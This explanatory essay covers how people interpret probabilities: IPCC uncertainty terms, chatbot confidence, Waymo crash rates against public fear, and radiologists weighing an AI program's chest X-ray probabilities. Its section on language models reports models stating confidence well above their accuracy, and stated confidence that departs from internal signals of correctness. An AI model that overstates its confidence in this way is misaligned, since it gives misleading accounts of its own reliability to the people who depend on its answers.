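The volunteers' answers varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the volunteers thought "very likely" meant less than 70%. The volunteers also gave the lowest and highest values they thought each term allowed. Even among those who could open the table, only 6% gave a range for "very likely" that stayed within the panel's definition, compared with 3% of those who had no table.

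Putting numbers in the sentence worked better, reducing the share of estimates outside the panel's definitions from 53% to 41%. That is still high, given that readers had the right range in front of them. Some may have given their own view of the climate instead of the panel's. Budescu and colleagues had also rewritten some sentences with double negatives, such as one about heat waves being very unlikely not to become more frequent. These may have confused readers, but they can't explain much of the misreading, because the team found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

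A later study, reported in Budescu (2016), *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, collected almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people took the terms to mean something closer to 50% than the panel intended. Putting numbers beside the words helped across samples and languages. Budescu also recommends changing the definitions to fit how people already use the words. When his team calculated new ranges from American answers, about 40% of Australian and British estimates fell within them, compared with 26% for the official ranges. The team was rescoring existing answers, so readers hadn't understood the sentences any better, but a panel that adopted the new ranges would be misunderstood less often.

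### A model's confidence and a reader's

A chatbot's answer can involve three different levels of confidence. Internal confidence comes from the probability a language model computes for each possible next token. On a four-option question, it is the probability the model gives to its chosen letter, compared with the other three. Stated confidence is the number or phrase the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. The reader's confidence is the reader's estimate of how likely the answer is to be right.

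*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares language models' internal confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Participants saw each answer with the model's explanation, but no probability, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

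| Model | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but the explanations left out most of that information. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also thought the models were more accurate than they were. This overestimate may be smaller in everyday use, because the study deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models therefore got only 50 to 63% right, and people used to better answers would naturally guess too high.

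In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanation. Readers' confidence followed the wording, as it should. It also rose with length, although the extra text didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and one of these phrases, a difference too small to be meaningful.

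When the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Across the experiments, they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one, they were right less often than the model was. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so when warned that the model was unsure, they had no better way to choose an answer, whereas a radiologist given the same warning could order another scan.

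### How well stated confidence tracks accuracy

Those models are now old, and several 2026 studies have tested newer ones. They mostly measure stated confidence, because companies often don't give outsiders access to the internal probabilities. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 four-option questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would give a Brier score of

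0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. The one person who took the test, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, with 0.367.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues call Claude Opus 4.6 the best-calibrated model, but the Brier score doesn't measure calibration alone. Ana and Ben are equally well calibrated and have different scores. In fact, Claude Opus 4.6 stated too little confidence on all four types of question in the test. Its good score must come partly from being right more often and from stating higher confidence when it was right, which is also what a person deciding whether to rely on it would want.

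Some more recent models are still overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98 out of 100 and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the plain version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. The paper also reports that models from six companies stated a confidence above 80 for 72% of their wrong answers. This figure doesn't by itself show poor calibration, because a model that stated 90 for every answer and was right nine times out of ten would be perfectly calibrated, even though it stated 90 for all of its wrong answers.

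Stated confidence can also differ from the model's own internal probabilities. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models got only 16 to 29% of a set of hard questions right. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above their internal confidence on the same questions. One plausible explanation, from *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), is that a model learns from text how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do. However, the better results in *ConfidenceBench* suggest that some models have learned more than how to express confidence.

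*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence of this split inside the networks. It found one direction in the models' activations that tracked whether an answer was right, and another that tracked stated confidence. The two were almost at right angles, so a change along one is almost no help in predicting a change along the other. When the researchers read the first direction and steered the stated figure to match it, calibration improved by a factor of four to seven. The network therefore held information about whether its answer was right that its stated confidence did not reflect.

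Models seem to use probability words with roughly their usual meanings. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put numbers on 11 such expressions. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but gave most of them somewhat higher values. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. These comparisons use people's average answers, though, and the volunteers who read the climate report differed widely on what "very likely" meant. A model that matched their average would still mislead many of them.

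### How people read a chatbot's confidence

People interpret the percentage beside a chatbot's answer in different ways, as they do with a rain forecast. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people who regularly used AI. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the source it cited. One person thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its answer, so she didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Interviews with eight people, all under 30, can't show how common each reading is, but the readings differ in the same way as the "days", "time" and "region" readings of a rain forecast.

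Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 people, who saw chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some also saw a confidence label, a percentage or a list of sources, and others saw none of these. These indicators had a small effect on how accurate people thought an answer was and how much they trusted the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were only slightly more confident in their own decisions when an AI system was more certain. When they saw no explanation, their average confidence rose from 5.68 to 5.88 on a seven-point scale.

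Hedged wording had a larger effect in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), where 210 people judged messages from an AI placing puzzle pieces. With generic messages, people rated the AI's wrong moves as highly as its right ones. When the messages described the piece, right moves scored 16.8 points out of 100 higher than wrong ones, and adding hedges widened the gap to 27.7 points. In an exploratory "self-hedged" condition, the gap was only 8.8 points. Hedging therefore helps readers when it appears where the model is likely to be wrong, and a model that can't identify those places gives them little useful information by hedging.

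### When numbers lead to better decisions

People can still make better decisions when a forecast includes a probability. In experiments published in 2012, Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc asked people to play the manager of a road maintenance company and decide each night whether to pay to salt the roads. Some saw only the forecast low temperature, while others also saw the probability that it would freeze. Those who saw the probability made better decisions overall, salting more often when it was worth doing and less often when it wasn't. They also trusted the forecast more.

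Knowing the probability of frost helps people decide whether to salt a road. If salting costs $1,000 and an untreated icy road costs $6,000, it pays to salt whenever the chance of frost is above one in six. People can't do this calculation from a forecast low of one degree above freezing, because they can't tell whether the chance of frost is 10% or 40%. Even with the probability, they may give small risks more or less weight than the calculation warrants, as they seem to with driverless cars.

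These experiments avoided much of the confusion over rain because the probability referred to one clear event, frost that night, which was what the manager had to decide about. In the climate experiments, numbers worked better beside the words than in a separate table. For rain, Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest telling people that a 30% chance means it rains after three out of ten such forecasts, and that the percentage doesn't refer to the area, duration or amount. Counts of this kind also help doctors interpret test results. Adding that there is a 70% chance of no rain at all would rule out the "time" and "region" interpretations in a few words.

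A company could do the same for a chatbot by printing a note next to an answer, such as "Of 100 earlier medical answers with this confidence, 80 were right." It would need a separate record for each subject, because *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* found that overconfidence varied from task to task. A record of gardening answers would be the wrong reference class for a question about a drug's side effects.

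## Driverless cars: crash rates and the sense of danger

People can understand exactly what a probability refers to and still disagree about how much it should count. Safety researchers measure driverless cars by crashes per million miles, and the best-studied fleet has crashed much less often per mile than human drivers. Yet most American drivers say they are afraid to ride in a driverless car. Officials who decide whether to allow the cars have to deal with both the crash rates and the fear.

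### Crashes per million miles

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, independently compared human drivers with the driverless taxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google. Its July preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), covers Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles there without a human driver, and people drove about 222 billion. The comparison leaves out freeways, where the driverless taxis did not yet run.

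The two sets of crash records differ because federal rules made companies report even a scraped undercarriage, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The team therefore read 736 incident reports from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the incidents, including 64 that involved a driverless Waymo.

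| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| Crashes with a non-fatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) |
| Running into the car in front | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
| Crashes with a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |

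Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower. The cyclist ratio comes from only three crashes, so the true risk to cyclists could be far lower or far higher than with human drivers.

Other companies don't publish enough mileage data for anyone to calculate their crash rates. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, avoided this problem by comparing the types of crash instead of their frequency. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front 0.12 times as often as another vehicle hit them from behind (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers the ratio is 1. With Waymo excluded, the estimate was similar but much less certain, at 0.14 (0 to 0.45). These ratios don't show how often the other companies' cars crash.

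### How the baseline affects the result

In Waymo's published comparison, which covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers had 3.77. The methods come from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers, and outsiders can download the data.

The two comparisons use very different human baselines. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so it multiplies the police count by 1/0.68, or 1.47. It also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its taxis drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous. Teoh and colleagues use police reports without a correction, and their area includes Oakland and other places around San Francisco.

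In both comparisons, Waymo's injury rate across all cities is still slightly under a fifth of the human rate. This agreement is reassuring because the methods differ so much. But in San Francisco alone, the rate is 10% of the human rate by Waymo's own figures and 24% by those of Teoh and colleagues, so results for one city depend heavily on the baseline.

Both baselines also include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the ratios compare Waymo with the way people actually drive. Sober, attentive drivers would have a lower crash rate. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare Waymo with either group, but nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

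Another objection is that driverless cars often travel empty, so there are fewer people to hurt. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. In Jang's data, 28.1% of driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 65.6% of human ones, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the share with an injury rose to 43.8% and the gap shrank to 21.8 points. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo points out that its rate of crashes with an inflated airbag is also 82% below the human rate, and that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, so empty cars cannot explain this difference.

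### Too few miles to measure deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes among the driverless cars, but the cars had driven too few miles for this to be strong evidence of safety. Human drivers had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or about one per 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would produce 1.1 on average, with a chance of e^(−1.1), or 33%, of producing none.

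Over 271.3 million miles, the same human rate gives an average of about six. A fleet that halved the risk would average three, but a fleet no safer than people would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to compare deaths alone, and includes them in the category "serious injury or worse". Its figures imply about three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. With a count of three, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from 0.6 to 8.8, and even the upper end would be a reduction of roughly 85%. That is strong evidence of a reduction in serious injuries, but a rare fault at high speed could affect deaths differently.

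Individual deaths are also hard to interpret. A 2026 news report, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road. An oncoming car then hit the motorcyclist, who died, and the car's driver fled.

### Public fear and the Cruise crash

The motoring organisation AAA surveys American drivers about self-driving cars each year. In 2025, 13% said they would trust one to drive them, up from 9% a year earlier (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*). *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (F&I and Showroom, 2025) reports that 61% of the more than 1,000 drivers interviewed were fearful, down from 66%. Most of the drivers surveyed had probably never ridden in a driverless car, and Waymo has driven most of its miles since the survey.

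A single crash can influence policy more than millions of uneventful miles. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her too, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Later that month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. It said that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department also said Cruise had not at first disclosed the dragging, but Cruise disputed this.

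Cruise then took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. The federal road-safety regulator also took action against Cruise for failing to report the crash fully. Neither regulator's case depended on whether Cruise's cars crashed more or less often than human drivers.

### How people weight small chances

One possible explanation for the fear is that people exaggerate small chances. In 1992, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 25 graduate students to choose between gambles and sure amounts of money. The choices fitted a formula that replaces each probability, p, with a decision weight, w(p):

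w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

The number g sets how far the weights depart from the probabilities. When g is 1, the two are equal. For losses, the typical student had a g of 0.69. For a 1% chance of a loss, 0.01^0.69 is 0.0417 and 0.99^0.69 is 0.9931. Their sum, 1.0348, becomes 1.051 when raised to the power 1/0.69. The weight is 0.0417/1.051 = 0.040, so the typical student treated a 1% chance of a loss roughly as if it were 4%. By the same formula, the student treated a 90% chance as if it were 77%.

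For very small chances, the denominator is close to 1, so the weight is roughly p^0.69. Making a car five times as safe then multiplies the weight by 0.2^0.69, or about 0.33, so the car would feel only three times as safe. This extends the formula well beyond its evidence, which came from gambles over money with no chance below 1%.

The formula also can't explain why people fear driverless cars more than ordinary ones. Fatal crashes are rare in both, so people should exaggerate both risks. But the weight always rises with the probability, so the safer car should still feel safer. Something else must make people treat the two risks differently.

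### Learning the odds from experience

People learn about the two risks in different ways. In 2004, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues gave one group of students written descriptions of gambles. Another group learned the odds by pressing buttons and seeing what each gamble paid. One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Most of those who read the odds chose the certain loss, while most of those who pressed the buttons chose the gamble. People who learn odds from experience tend to give rare events less weight than their probability warrants.

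This is partly because small samples often miss rare events. Someone who tries the gamble seven times has a 0.9⁷, or 48%, chance of never seeing the loss. A driver's own experience is also a small sample. At the human rate in the IIHS data, a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would have a police-reported crash about once in 20 years and a fatal one about once in 3,800 years. Most people's own driving therefore seems safe to them. They mostly know driverless cars from descriptions, and news reports describe the crashes rather than the uneventful trips. This would make ordinary driving feel safer than it is and driverless cars feel more dangerous than they are, although Hertwig's students chose between gambles, not cars.

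### Dread, unfamiliarity and control

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues found that people's sense of danger depends on more than how many people a hazard kills. They asked people to rate dozens of hazards on characteristics such as how new each one was and how much control people had over it. In a 1987 summary, Slovic reported that two factors accounted for most of the differences between hazards. The first, dread, is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, fatal, potentially catastrophic and unfair in who bears the risk. The second, unfamiliarity, is high for those that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored high on both. In one comparison, students ranked it the most dangerous of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th.

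The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Slovic also argued that an accident with an unfamiliar technology works as a warning. A train crash may kill many people without changing how people view trains, but a small accident at a nuclear plant suggests that the operators don't understand the plant. The Cruise crash could be seen in the same way, because the car hit a person and then drove on with her underneath, which suggested that it might fail in other situations its designers had not foreseen.

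A passenger in a driverless car also has no control over it. In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them. Most drivers trust their own driving. In a 1981 study by the psychologist Ola Svenson, 88% of an American group thought they were safer drivers than the group's median member, which can be true of at most half.

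People also blame human drivers and automated cars differently. In a 2020 study, Edmond Awad and colleagues described crashes in which a person and an automated car shared control and both made mistakes, and people blamed the person more. A driverless taxi has no driver, so people presumably blame the company and the officials who issued its permit. Those officials may therefore expect more blame for one death the cars cause than credit for several they prevent.

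### How much safer the cars must be

Several studies have tried to measure how safe people want driverless cars to be. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from self-driving and human-driven cars. They fitted a curve to the answers for each type of car and compared the risks that equal shares of people accepted. To be tolerable, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, which would prevent 75 to 80% of current road deaths. To be broadly accepted, they had to reduce current traffic risk a hundredfold, a level of safety that Insurance Journal (2018) compares to that of trains and commercial flights.

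Peng Liu said in an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can't Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, that one survey was not conclusive. Liu, Wang and Vincent later ran four studies in China and South Korea and again found that people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars.

By the IIHS figures, Waymo's cars are 3.2 times as safe as human drivers for all police-reportable crashes and 5.3 times as safe for injuries, with an interval of roughly 3 to 9 for the injury figure. They may therefore already meet the lower standard for injuries, but the standard is about deaths, and it is too early to say whether they meet it for those. Meeting it might not remove people's fear, because someone can agree to a number in a survey and still be afraid to get into the car.

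Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, link the extreme safety people demand of driverless cars to algorithm aversion (a tendency to distrust algorithms even when they outperform people) and illusory superiority (the belief that one is better than average). If a driver thinks her own crash risk is half the average, a car that is 20% safer than the average driver would seem to her to raise her risk by 60% (0.8/0.5 = 1.6). To be five times as safe as she thinks she is, the car would have to be ten times as safe as the average driver.

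A careful driver could accept all of Waymo's figures and still reasonably doubt that the car is much safer than she is, because crash statistics use averages, which a few bad drivers can raise. If nine drivers have one crash each and a tenth, who drinks, has 11, the average is two, and nine of the ten drivers are safer than that.

### The case for treating the fear as a mistake

If driverless cars prevent deaths, fear that delays them leads to more deaths. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect these cars to be flawless but accept the deaths that human drivers cause. Fear has probably caused road deaths before. Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more Americans than usual died in road crashes in the year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because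 people drove instead of flying.

Suppose human drivers cause 1,000 deaths a year in a region, and driverless cars with half the risk could take over 30% of the driving. These cars would save 150 lives a year. If officials instead waited four years for cars five times as safe as human drivers, 600 more people would die during the wait, and the safer cars would then save 240 lives a year. Even if the earlier cars never improved, it would take almost seven more years to make up for those 600 deaths. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that modelled choices like this under several assumptions and found that deploying earlier prevented more harm.

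The calculation changes if early crashes turn people against the cars. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2017), in *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles*, name overreaction to accidents as one of three obstacles to adoption. If a crash in the first year led officials to ban the cars for ten years, the early start would have saved few lives. So an official has to consider the public's reaction even if she thinks it is irrational.

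### What a death rate leaves out

The fear may also be a response to things a death rate doesn't measure, such as who bears the risk. Passengers choose to get into the taxi and benefit from the trip, but the pedestrian in San Francisco had done neither. A fleet could also reduce total injuries while injuring more cyclists. Waymo's figures are encouraging here, with nine crashes that injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected for human drivers, and seven that injured pedestrians, compared with 93. Still, pedestrians never agreed to share the road with these cars. They never agreed to share it with drunk drivers either, but drunk driving is illegal, while officials deliberately permit driverless cars.

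People may also care about who is held responsible for a crash. *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wu, 2023) reports engineer Philip Koopman's view that the main ethical issue is who decides that a car is safe enough, and on what data. The dispute over Cruise's disclosure was partly about this, and even a low crash rate would not have settled it, because regulators rely on companies to report crashes honestly. IIHS president David Harkey calls Waymo's cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but warns in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) that the current reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

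Driverless cars may also fail together. Suppose a fleet has 10,000 cars, and each has a separate 1-in-10,000 chance of a serious crash on any day. The fleet averages one crash a day and almost never has more than five. If the cars instead share software with a 1-in-10,000 chance each day of a fault that makes them all crash, the average is still one crash a day, but there is an 83% chance of five years without any. A good record is therefore weak evidence against a rare shared fault. Waymo's confidence intervals don't cover this risk, because they treat crashes as independent events.

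The example is extreme, and a company can also correct a shared fault in every car at once. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled construction sites. Federal data showed no Waymo incidents related to freeway construction in Phoenix, so the company acted there before the problem had caused a reported crash. But the pause also shows that, unlike a drunk driver, one weakness in the cars can affect several cities at the same time.

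The evidence strongly contradicts the belief that Waymo's cars injure people more often than human drivers do, so better information should change the minds of people who hold it. People who know the rates can still reasonably object to a company that hides a crash or updates its whole fleet at once. Regulators could address those objections by, for example, making permits depend on full crash reports and requiring companies to try new software on a few cars first.

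## Chest X-rays: combining a program's probability with a doctor's judgement

Unlike a driverless taxi, a medical program usually advises a doctor, who makes the final decision. She has to combine the program's probability with her own judgement, which is the fourth stage of a joint decision. Radiologists face this task more than most doctors. According to Knowable Magazine, about three quarters of the 1,400 AI medical devices that the American regulator had cleared by early 2026 were for radiology.

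### The experiment

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 227 professional radiologists combine a program's probability with their own judgement. The program was CheXpert, a neural network from 2019 trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It uses only the image and gives a probability for each of several abnormalities.

The radiologists read the X-rays of 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. They used a slider to state how likely each abnormality was, and said whether they would treat or follow up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a pale area that can mean fluid, pus or blood in the lung) and an abnormality of the heart or the centre of the chest.

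For some readings, the radiologists had only the X-ray. For others, they also had the program's probabilities, the patient's history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or both. The team used three designs:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 under each of the four conditions, and never saw the same patient twice.
- 33 radiologists in Vietnam read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.
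- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the program and then again with it.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the team asked five experienced chest radiologists to judge every case from the X-ray and the history. The team counted an abnormality as present if the average of the experts' probabilities was above 50%. "Accuracy" here means agreement with these experts, who could be wrong, though the main results held when the team defined the right answer in other ways.

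On its own, the program had an AUC of 0.85, which was better than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the program's, but did not make them significantly more accurate on average, and they took about 4% longer. Having the patient's history did reduce their average error, by 4%. The error is the distance between the stated probability and the right answer, so someone who says 30% when the abnormality is present has an error of 0.7.

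On average, gains on some cases cancelled out losses on others. Radiologists became more accurate when the program gave an abnormality a very low probability, and less accurate when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. They also improved on cases they had been unsure about, but got worse on cases where they had already confidently ruled the abnormality out. These losses are surprising because someone who combined evidence perfectly would not become less accurate on average with more information, since they could always ignore it.

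### How the evidence should combine

Suppose 2,500 people have a chest X-ray and 100 of them have a certain disease. The base rate, the share of people X-rayed who have the disease, is 4%. A faint shadow appears in 60% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it, which is 60 people with the disease and 240 without. So 20% of the people with the shadow have the disease, though the first two percentages might suggest that most of them do.

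Counting the people gives a different answer. The shadow appears in 60 of the 100 people with the disease and in 240 of the 2,400 without it, so only 60 of the 300 people with a shadow are ill, or 20%. Counts like these, called natural frequencies, help because they keep the large number of healthy people in view. In a 1998 study by Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer, doctors solved 46% of such problems when given natural frequencies and 10% when given percentages.

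A doctor who has seen the shadow should therefore put the chance of disease at 20%. Suppose a program flags the same patient because of a texture that the doctor can't see. It flags 60% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it, whether or not they have a shadow. Among the 300 people with a shadow, it flags 36 of the 60 who are ill and 24 of the 240 who are not. Of these 60 flagged people, 36 are ill, so the patient's chance of disease is now 60%.

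Bayes' rule gives the same result without counting people. It uses odds, the probability that the disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if ill / chance of the evidence if healthy).

The doctor's 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The flag is six times as likely if the patient is ill (60% against 10%), so the new odds are 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, which is a probability of 1.5/2.5 = 60%.

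Many programs give a probability instead of a flag, and the doctor then has to take the base rate into account. A calibrated program that used only the texture would give each person it flagged a 20% chance of disease, since 60 of those 300 people are ill. If the doctor has also reached 20%, based on the shadow, she should raise her estimate to 60%, because the base rate was only 4% and the program's 20% is therefore strong evidence of disease. She might instead take the matching figures as agreement and stay at 20%.

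### When both rely on the same shadow

The multiplication is correct only if the program's evidence is separate from the doctor's. If the program responds to the same shadow the doctor has seen, it flags the same 300 people, of whom 60 are ill, so her 20% was already right and the flag adds nothing. If she still multiplies the odds by six, she counts the shadow twice and gets 60%. A doctor and a program looking at one X-ray will usually share some of their evidence but not all of it, so the right answer will usually be between 20% and 60%.

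Double counting can even move the doctor's judgement in the wrong direction. Suppose the program gives a low score to everyone without a shadow and divides the 300 people who have a shadow as follows.

| Program's score | People | People with the disease | Share with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Medium | 200 | 20 | 10% |

A medium score means a 10% chance of disease, well above the base rate of 4%. The doctor has seen the shadow and already estimates a 20% chance, so she should lower her estimate to 10%. If she instead treats the score as evidence separate from the shadow, she multiplies her odds by about 2.7 and raises her estimate to 40%.

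### Two mistakes that partly offset each other

Agarwal and colleagues fitted a more flexible version of Bayes' rule to the radiologists' estimates:

final odds = (doctor's own odds)^d × (strength of the program's evidence)^b.

The strength of the evidence is the ratio from Bayes' rule, which was 6 in the example. An ideal reasoner would have d and b both equal to 1 and would allow for any overlap when working out the strength. In the best-fitting version, d was 0.88 and b was only 0.26, so the radiologists gave the program far too little weight compared with their own judgement. For the doctor whose own estimate was 20%, and separate evidence with a strength of 6, the formula gives odds of 0.25^0.88 × 6^0.26 = 0.47, or a probability of 32%, when the right answer is 60%.

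Giving the program too little weight can't explain why its help sometimes made radiologists less accurate. A doctor who made only this mistake would still improve, just by less than they could have. The team therefore compared versions of the formula that allowed for the overlap between the program's evidence and the radiologist's own with one that ignored it. The version that ignored the overlap fitted best, which suggests that the radiologists treated the program's evidence as separate from their own.

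When the program's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates after seeing it, whereas the team calculated that an ideal reasoner would have lowered them. This pattern closely resembles the medium score above. The team also estimated that ignoring the overlap would lead a radiologist to adjust an estimate in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, seeing the program's probability increased radiologists' average error by 0.042, whereas an ideal reasoner would have used it to reduce the error by 0.085.

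Double counting and giving the program too little weight partly offset each other. If the doctor and the program rely on exactly the same shadow, the correct probability is 20%. A doctor who double counts the shadow but gives the program the radiologists' low weight reaches 32%, while one who double counts and gives it full weight reaches 60%. Persuading doctors to trust the program more, without correcting the double counting, could therefore make them less accurate where the overlap is large.

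The formula describes how the radiologists behaved but does not explain why. They may reason badly about probabilities or misunderstand what the program responds to, and Agarwal and colleagues leave this open. The researchers registered the experiment in advance, but not this test of the formula. The average does not show how the radiologists differed from one another, and 48% of them did better with the program. CheXpert is also an old program, and the balance of gains and losses might differ with a more accurate one.

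### The wider evidence on people and machines together

The same result appears in tasks other than reading X-rays. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems. The combinations usually did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came in tasks where people had to make a decision, while tasks such as writing had better results. Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, still describe combinations that beat both the person and the AI as rare.

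The combination tended to beat both partners when people were better than the machine on their own, but it fell short of the machine when the machine was better. One plausible reason is that a person who is better at a task can also tell when the machine is wrong, while a weaker person overrules it in the wrong cases. In the X-ray experiment, the program was better than most of the radiologists, so one would expect the combination to do worse than the program alone.

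A study of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, had a more encouraging result. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked six eye doctors to decide whether photographs showed the disease. The doctors had no help in one task, saw the program's answer and its confidence in another, and in a third also saw boxes around the regions that contributed most to that answer. Each task had 60 photographs, 20 each of healthy eyes, mild disease and moderate disease.

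| | No help | Answer and confidence | Answer, confidence and regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all photographs | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Correct, healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Correct, mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Seconds per photograph | 15.2 | 15.9 | 11.7 |

The program clearly helped the doctors, but the study is little evidence that a doctor with the program beats the program alone. The team chose the photographs so that the program was right on exactly 75% of them, and 75% is within the margin of error of both aided results. The doctors also had a lot of room to improve. Two thirds of the photographs showed the disease, so answering "disease" every time would have scored 67%, more than the doctors scored without help.

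The boxes seem most useful for mild disease, where the doctors scored significantly better than they did unaided only when they had the boxes. But the difference between having the boxes and having just the answer could be due to chance. The gain in speed has stronger statistical support, although practice may explain some of it if the doctors did the tasks in the same order. Three of the six doctors also co-wrote the paper.

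Knowable Magazine also reports on an analysis of 43 clinical trials, which found that doctors detect more polyps during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, when a program helps them. The doctor can move the camera and look again at a spot the program has marked. This extra evidence can settle whether the spot is a polyp, so she doesn't have to work out how much weight to give a probability.

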